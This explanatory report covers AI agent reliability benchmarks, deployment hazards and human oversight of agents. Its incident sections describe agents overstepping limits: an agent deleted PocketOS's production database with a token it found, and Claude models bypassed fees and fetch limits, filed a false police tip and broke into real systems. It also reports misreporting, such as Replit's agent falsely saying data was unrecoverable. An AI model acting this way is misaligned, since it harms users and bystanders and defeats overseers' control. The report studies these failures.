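The table shows results for four of the models on the τ-bench subset. They come from three pages of Princeton's dashboard: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for the two Gemini models, the *Provider* page for Google. Dashboard figures here and below are as of late November 2026.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
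|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | April 2025 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 59.0% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

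With only 26 tasks, each accounts for almost 4% of the result, so small differences between models mean little. But calibration and safety clearly improved from the oldest model to the newest, while outcome consistency rose only slightly. Discrimination was much better in GPT-5.5 but close to chance in Gemini 3.5 Flash.

#### Consistency

Outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 models. The agents were more consistent in the types of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and conclude that agents need more stable planning as well as better choices of action.

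Costs also varied between runs, particularly on GAIA. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a resource consistency of 0.61 for GPT-5.5. By the formula, the model's use of resources typically varied between runs by about half the average, so a company could not reliably predict the cost of one such task from the cost of the last.

Outcome consistency is hard to interpret without accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.84 for consistency, but Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2%, so Claude 3 Haiku's score mostly reflects repeated failure on the same questions. Consistent failure may also help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, though Rabanser and colleagues attribute that to larger models having more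 possible ways to solve a task.

The published accuracy and outcome consistency scores can be used to estimate pass^2, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task twice in a row. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 4p̂² − 4p̂ + 1, the two scores together determine the average of p̂², which is close to pass^2. On τ-bench, after a correction for the small number of runs, pass^2 is about one in eight for Claude 3 Haiku and nearly three in four for GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83 between the two models, a change that a traveller would notice far less than the improvement in pass^2. GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA, with an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60. The same calculation gives it only about an even chance of answering a typical question there correctly twice in a row.

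#### Robustness

Most models still performed well when tools failed. Averaged over the two benchmarks, robustness to faults ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and nine of the 15 models scored at least 0.99. Changes in data formats and tool names also had little effect. Rewording requests had a larger effect, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents can handle a server error but have trouble with a casually worded request.

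Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 for rewording on GAIA, as its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32% when the questions contained typos and abbreviations. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.88, with a drop from 79.2% to about 70%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading has a limited effect on a τ-bench airline task because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid. An agent that slightly misreads a GAIA research question may start with a different web search and move further from the answer at each step. Agents that appear robust in a controlled test may therefore be less robust in an unconstrained setting.

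Robustness scores also depend on an agent's baseline accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1.00 for robustness to rewording on τ-bench, but only because rewording did not lower its usual 20.5% accuracy.

#### Predictability

Early models tended to report high confidence whether or not they had succeeded, but newer ones are much better calibrated. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its success rate by 11 percentage points on average (a calibration score of 0.89), compared with 67 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

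Identifying which tasks an agent has failed is harder than estimating how often it succeeds. On GAIA, the calibration of Google's Flash models rose from 0.63 in version 2.5 to 0.79 in version 3.5, but their discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matched its success rate more closely but was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether accuracy improved when they ignored each agent's least confident answers. On τ-bench, it improved modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and little or not at all for the other models.

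This weakness limits one way to reduce human review. A travel agency might want its clerk to check only the 20% of changes the agent is least confident about. If discrimination is close to 0.5, those changes contain about 20% of the mistakes, so the clerk would catch about as many by checking a random 20%. An outside signal might work better, such as the number of stops on the trip or whether a tool returned an error.

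#### Safety

Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64% of τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common violation for all models was getting a charge, refund or other amount of money wrong. Newer models do not always break fewer rules. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a violation rate of about 5% for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December 2025 model. That is slightly below GPT-5.5's rate, although GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 60.3%.

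The severity of violations improved less than their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score on τ-bench was 0.40. The average weight of its violations was therefore 0.60, slightly above the weight for a medium-severity violation. That figure is based on a handful of runs judged by GPT-4o, which could have made mistakes.

#### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

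The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy was 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku and 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while their overall reliability scores were 0.69 and 0.85. The most reliable model scored 0.87 and had 74.6% accuracy.

These two scales are not directly comparable. A model that fails at almost everything can score 0.69, because the score counts repeated failure as consistency and measures robustness only against the model's own baseline accuracy. That leaves little room for the score to rise, so a small increase can accompany a large improvement for users, as the pass^2 estimates show. The evidence is stronger for particular weaknesses than for a general lag. Discrimination has not improved steadily, and GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on open-ended questions than on airline tasks.

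The dashboard contains no model released after May 2026, so it does not show whether later models, such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, have the same weaknesses.

### Repeated runs by computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies why such agents fail at tasks they have already completed. It uses OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real desktop software, on which some agents score higher than people.

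One agent, which combined GPT-5 with a scaffold called Agent S3, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, even though its instructions were the same.

The researchers then looked for causes by changing one condition at a time. The table shows their results for three models, with three runs per task.

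| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success in a single run | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Success in all three runs | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| All three, with cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| All three, with clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| All three, with up to five retries but no specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
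| All three, with up to five retries and specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

If GPT-5 had the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all three runs only 19% of the time. It actually does so 45.4% of the time because successes cluster on the easier tasks, as they did in the analysis of METR's data.

Randomness in the models explains only part of the inconsistency, so developers can't expect to make an agent reliable just by turning it off. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller open models, the rate of success in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Every model still succeeded less often in all three runs than in a single run. Having the agents follow a fixed plan every time helped little more. Changes to the screen that had no effect on the task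 also made Claude less reliable, while the drop for GPT-5 was too small to be statistically significant.

Unclear instructions were a larger cause. An instruction can have several reasonable interpretations, and the agent may choose a different one each time, even though only one passes the test. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, GPT-5 succeeded in all three runs on 57.6% of tasks, up from 45.4%. Specific feedback after a failure helped even more, especially for Kimi.

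The improvements from feedback are probably larger than an ordinary user would get. The researchers used the benchmark's own scoring program to write the clearer instructions, and a simulated user drew on the scoring results to give feedback after each failure. A real traveller may not notice that an agent chose the wrong fare until the day of the flight. Still, the results support letting an agent ask questions before it acts. An agent told to "move my Lisbon flight" could ask which of two flights the traveller means, so that it doesn't guess differently on different days.

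### What happens when a tool is wrong?

The Princeton study found that agents cope well with tools that visibly fail. Agents cope much less well when a tool returns a plausible but wrong answer without an error message. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools and secretly altered what the tools returned.

The researchers tested three kinds of tool. The first was web search, which the agents used to answer 418 factual questions. The researchers rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, so a search for the German chancellor, for example, might return Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In the second test, the agents summarised documents with the help of a sub-agent, another language model that read each document and reported back. The researchers replaced one of the main claims in each report with a false one. The third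 tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers changed the size of the results by 1% to 100%, sometimes also reversing the sign.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the agents repeated the false content in their final answers, which they call the adoption rate. Adopting a tool's answer is often reasonable, since people give agents tools to get information the model lacks. The researchers therefore also calculated an override rate, which counts only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

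| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models, most of which were small or medium-sized. The researchers also ran the search test on four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6), using a subset of the questions. All four adopted the false answer about half the time, and their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%.

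Agents sometimes repeated errors that were easy to spot. When search results gave an answer unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. In the arithmetic test, OpenAI's models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without a tool, but when the code tool returned an altered result, they gave that result for about half or more of the problems they could solve. They were much less likely to accept the same wrong number from a user than from the code tool.

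It's harder to say whether the agents were wrong to believe the search results. The answer to a question about current events may have changed since the model was trained, in which case an agent should trust the search over its memory. But the override rate was also above 50% for questions whose answers never change. All 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered results. The search test used the same false answer every time for a given question, so searching again would not necessarily have exposed it.

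Tool errors reduced accuracy more when an agent needed two tools. In one test, six models had to find a fact through search or a sub-agent and then use it in a calculation. They got over 98% of tasks right when both tools worked, but 20% to 26% when both returned false information.

The agents sometimes showed signs of noticing that a result was false. They often made extra tool calls after receiving it, and some of their written reasoning questioned it or contained the correct answer. They still gave the user the false result, rarely with a warning, so a person who read only the final answer would usually not know that the agent had found a conflict.

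Of the remedies Yang and colleagues tried, instructing the models to verify what tools return worked best. It reduced adoption for all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Labeling a search source as unreliable helped somewhat, and further training brought only limited gains.

The study shows that repeating a task is not enough to test an agent's reliability. If an airline's fare tool returns £45 when the real fee is £95, an agent that always accepts the tool's output will make the same mistake every time. It would score perfectly on outcome consistency, even though the traveller would pay £50 more than expected. The study doesn't show how often tools are wrong in practice, because the researchers deliberately altered the tools' outputs.

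### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability tests would become unnecessary only for an agent with perfect accuracy. They add that agents are likely to remain far from perfect on the tasks that matter most, because researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. A leaderboard that includes models newer than any in their study supports this. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%.

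The objection is partly right, though. On OSWorld, the more accurate models kept more of their accuracy over repeated runs. The rate at which Kimi succeeded in all three runs was 70% of its single-run success rate, compared with 79% for GPT-5 and 87% for Claude. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but improving an agent's accuracy seems to be one of the best ways to make it more consistent. It is less clear that greater accuracy helps an agent recognise its own failures, since Gemini 3.5 Flash was far more accurate than its predecessor on GAIA but worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

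A second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. People want a brainstorming tool to produce different ideas each time, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each metric to suit their purpose, or leave it out. The objection applies mainly to the metrics that compare an agent's actions. Outcome consistency, as they define it, depends only on whether each run succeeds, and few users would want that to vary. A brainstorming agent that produced different but equally useful ideas would still score 1. However, because users choose the weights, two companies could rank the same agents differently, and a company selling an agent could choose weights that favour it.

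The limited scope of the tests is a more serious problem. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used just one scaffold for each. They plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. Their results show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA. A company that had tested the model only on structured customer-service work would have a poor idea of how it behaves on open-ended research.

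The tests also leave out deliberate attacks, such as prompt injection, and cover only a few of the changes that agents encounter in use. The researchers minimized randomness where they could, so agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings than they were in the tests. Rare disasters are the hardest to measure. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Five runs of 26 airline tasks give only 130 attempts, far too few to measure even a failure that happens once in 1,000.

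## Which deployments raise the most concern?

A few hundred test runs cannot show how often an agent will cause a disaster, so anyone deploying one also has to consider how much damage a single mistake could do. The damage depends at least as much on the deployment as on the model. A coding agent that deletes the wrong data on a test machine wastes an afternoon, but the same agent can disrupt a business for a weekend if it has a key to the company's live systems, as a small software company found in April 2026.

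### Five features that make a deployment hazardous

Irreversible actions are hazardous because nobody can repair the mistake after finding it. Whether a user can undo an action often depends on someone else's system. For example, a bank may be able to recall a payment for an hour. A hosting company may keep data for two days after a customer deletes it on the website, but destroy it immediately when a program sends the same command. The person who sets up an agent may not learn these rules until something goes wrong.

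When an agent has broad access, a mistake can affect more things. Online services recognise a program by its credentials, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a key). An agent can use a credential for anything the service allows, even if its user intended something narrower. If a traveller gives a booking agent access to their whole email account so that it can find one confirmation, the agent could also delete ten years of messages. An agent can also use any credentials it finds for itself, for example in a file on the same computer.

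Agents are more likely to make mistakes when they read untrusted inputs, such as web pages, emails and customers' messages, because these may be wrong or contain a prompt injection. Even if only one web page in 10,000 contains an injection, an agent that reads 200 pages a day will encounter one about every 50 days. The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's access. An attacker can do little with an agent that can only sort emails into folders, but could use one that can also open private files and send messages to leak those files.

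Many agents affect people who did not choose them, such as patients, shop customers or strangers who run websites. These people cannot judge how much to trust an agent they don't know about, and they cannot limit its access. They may also suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

Slow detection lets losses build up. Suppose an agent misreads a refund rule and overpays 30 refunds a day by £20 each. The error costs £600 if somebody notices it on the first day, and £42,000 if nobody notices for ten weeks. Delay can also make a reversible action irreversible, because cancellation periods end, new backups replace old ones and people act on false information.

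The table rates a typical agent in each of six kinds of work on the five features. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured these hazards on a common scale.

| Deployment | Irreversible actions | Broad access | Untrusted inputs | Effects on others | Slow detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software operations | High | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Customer service and payments | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
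| Open web browsing | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Personal assistants | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Health care | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Critical infrastructure | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because one feature can outweigh the rest. An agent that controls part of a power grid mostly reads data from the operator's own equipment, but one wrong command could cut off power to thousands of homes. In health care, a mistake can stay hidden because its effects look like the patient's illness. Software operations have a low rating for slow detection because people quickly notice when a system stops working, but a subtle fault in an agent's code could go unnoticed for months.

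The ratings also depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that drafts maintenance reports for a power company is much less hazardous than one that operates the company's switches, and a hospital agent that suggests appointment times is less hazardous than one that changes doses. A deployer therefore needs to rate the agent rather than its industry.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live production database, which held its customers' records. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

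The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match what the system expected. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

The agent needed a token to delete a volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete the volume, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the production database, and its backups were deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

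The next morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

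PocketOS eventually got all its data back, according to Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane feared when writing, but the rental firms and their customers had already been through a weekend of confusion.

#### The agent's error

The agent took a destructive action nobody had requested, used a credential it hadn't been given for the task, and didn't check what the volume contained. Any one of these should have been reason enough to stop and ask.

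When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed that only the staging environment would lose data. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from other incidents in 2026, writing in a September assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

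The rule the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane's account suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It did not mention storage at a hosting company. A careful programmer would have seen that the same principle applied, but a deployer can't write a rule for every case in advance.

#### Faults in access and backups

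A tired employee or a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same volume. Crane blames Railway for making this possible and Cursor for advertising ineffective protections against destructive actions. Abdelwahab accepts part of the criticism. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through Railway's application programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays deleting backups.

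The two companies disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane claims that every Railway token gave full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it might not have suited PocketOS, which needed the token to manage web addresses for its services, presumably including the live ones. The limits Abdelwahab describes control where a token works, while Crane was also asking for limits on what it can do, such as letting it change web addresses but not delete storage.

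Their accounts of the backups also differ. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS did not know whether it could rely on these copies, so it had to act as if the data were gone.

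Crane and Railway each had a reason to stress the other's faults, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting and promotes its own tools for AI agents. But their accounts agree on the main events, which show that the agent's error started the incident and that the design of the token, the API and the backups determined how much damage it did. If the agent had found no token, it would only have failed to finish a routine task.

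### Two earlier cases

In July 2025, an AI agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development and live databases separate.

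The false statement about recovery was a second error, and it could have done more harm than the deletion. An agent that has caused an accident is a poor source of advice on the damage, since a user who believed this statement might have started rebuilding the database by hand or overwritten data that was still recoverable.

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, using a payment card saved in his grocery service account. Fowler had asked it only to search. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

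The loss was small, and Fowler found out quickly. The same error would have been much worse with a non-refundable flight or a transfer of someone's savings. In all three cases, the agent's instructions should have prevented the action, but it had a credential or saved card that let it act anyway.

### Agents on the open internet

On the open internet, an agent's mistakes can affect people who have no connection with its user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes such mistakes by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government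 agencies.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Most of the cases fit a pattern it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The PocketOS agent behaved in much the same way when it met a credential mismatch while doing ordinary work for a customer, which suggests that persistence also happens outside tests.

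#### The false police tip

The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page with information about an unsolved murder and a form for public tips. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness and submitted it.

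According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip mentioned a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But it had not told the model to avoid forms, and nothing in the form would have shown a program that submitting it was destructive. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

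The police never acted on the tip, which was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. This was good luck, since Anthropic did not know about the tip and had no control over the police's spam filter.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) confirms. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they could have followed a false lead for more than two months before anyone warned them.

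The delay occurred at a company that builds agents and keeps detailed records of what they do, but the records alone did not bring the error to anyone's attention. Anthropic began the review in July to look for more serious incidents, and only later widened it to actions like this one. It has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. Rijo notes that Anthropic's new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report, but this is the company's claim about its own tools, and it covers only cases the company already knew about.

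#### More serious incidents in testing

Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The outside company that supplied the tests had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet, although according to their instructions the models had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

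One model stopped its attack when it recognised that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. Another recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack a system and Anthropic's products have additional safeguards. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks but less reassuring about recklessness in general.

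Neither the developer nor most of the victims noticed these incidents promptly. The news site Forkast reports that two of the first three affected organisations did not know about them until Anthropic made contact on 27 July. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It also warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one is impossible. Agents are therefore likely to be more hazardous where websites fail, passwords expire and instructions contradict each other than in a demonstration where everything works.

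In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing without its usual product safeguards broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the incident arose in internal testing rather than customer use, and that OpenAI took about a week to recognise it.

### Deployments in finance and health care

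Accidents are more likely to make the news than routine work, so a fair assessment should also include deployments that worked. One of the largest early examples is the assistant that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used for customer-service tasks such as refunds and returns. In February 2024, Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and contacted the company again about the same problem 25% less often, and that the average time to resolve a request fell from 11 minutes to under two.

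Klarna published these figures itself, when it had a reason to impress investors. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company's focus on cost had lowered the quality of its service, and Klarna began hiring people again for customer service. The problem was poor service rather than a financial disaster, as might be expected when a refund tool gives an agent limited access, the company can correct most wrong refunds, and customers who don't get their money usually complain.

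In health care, some of the best evidence comes from a system that only gave advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. A language model checked clinicians' notes during each visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients reported feeling better.

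The tool could not prescribe drugs or order tests, so it was not an agent, and clinicians could ignore a bad warning. The results support using language models as a second check on medical decisions, but they do not show that an agent could safely make those decisions alone.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that allowed a system from the company Doctronic to renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs, excluded pain medication and drugs for attention disorders, and required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. These rules reduced the risk, because a renewal continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, the excluded drugs are among the easiest to misuse, and the early reviews gave doctors a chance to find repeated errors quickly. However, if an error occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is only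 about a 22% chance that it would appear in 250 reviews.

How sensitive a deployment sounds can be a poor guide to its risk. Klarna, Penda and Utah each used AI in work that sounds sensitive but limited what the system could do, while the PocketOS agent was doing routine work with access to almost everything.

### How often do agents cause serious harm?

These cases show how agents can cause harm, but not how often they do. Failure rates are hard to estimate because many failures stay private and hardly anyone counts all the runs.

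Public incident collections rely mainly on press reports. The PocketOS deletion became known because its founder wrote a dramatic post about it. A company that quietly restores a backup after the same mistake will probably not appear in any collection. The collections can also preserve early and incomplete accounts. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Railway API*, mentions that Railway helped recover the PocketOS data. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery.

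The number of incidents in each field is a poor measure of which is the most dangerous. Coding agents appear in many reports, but programmers also use agents far more than most people do. If coding agents had five times as many incidents as shopping agents but ten times as many runs, their incident rate would be half as high. A rise in reported incidents from one year to the next could also come from wider use, more press attention or stricter reporting rules.

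In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, 80% of organisations using agents said the agents had taken unintended actions. SailPoint benefits when customers worry about this, and "unintended" can cover anything from opening the wrong file to leaking a password. Even if the figure is right, it does not give a failure rate, because that depends on how many tasks each organisation ran. If every organisation ran 10,000 tasks, each with the same independent chance of going wrong, 80% of them would see at least one failure if about one task in 6,200 failed. If they each ran a million tasks, the rate would be about one in 620,000.

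AI developers could calculate better rates because they have records of their agents' runs. Anthropic did not do this in its October report, which, as Rijo points out, gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of records reviewed. The company's earlier review of security incidents gives both. The first scan covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 records. A much wider scan of about 481 million internal records found four incidents, including the same three, or one per 120 million records.

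The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they describe almost the same incidents. The wider scan included many records in which the model had no chance to do this kind of damage, which makes its rate look lower. The narrower scan concentrated on unusually risky tests without normal safeguards, which makes its rate look higher. Both scans could miss incidents, as the first scan did. Neither rate is the rate for customers, who use different tools and safeguards and do not usually ask an agent to break into anything.

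The unit of counting also matters, because a low rate per completion can mean a much higher rate per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them to finish a task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the acts were independent, a task with 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of including at least one such act. At that rate, a company that runs 5,000 such tasks a month would see about 50 with a circumvented restriction. The true rate could be much lower, since 0.01% is only an upper limit, and most of these acts may do no harm. Whether any of them did serious damage would depend mainly on what the agent had access to.

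## Can people keep control of an agent at work?

The most familiar way to keep control of an agent is to require a permission prompt before each action. A prompt might have saved PocketOS's database, but only if the person who saw it had read the command and understood what it would delete.

### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read such prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

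Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

According to the published counts, the testers would have added little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The testers were a poor backup because the check also caught nearly every command they refused.

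The experiment may have understated how well people catch dangerous commands at work. The testers did not know the environment and had nothing at stake. An engineer who knows which database holds the customers' records is more likely to recognise a dangerous command and has more reason to look for one. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Even an engineer who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers would miss about 59%.

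Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and a week after publishing the study, it made the automated check the default for most subscribers, which lets them run agents for longer without stopping. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers, since those who click fastest see the most prompts. The headline comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

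Records of ordinary use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting a job. Anthropic infers from the low figure that many people click through prompts without reading them, but a perfectly attentive user would reject only 1% if 99 in 100 commands were harmless. People also reject plans for reasons other than danger, such as disliking a design. The gap does show that users will disagree with the agent when it presents something they can judge. Users' settings are better evidence that they are impatient with prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

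For its last comparison, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

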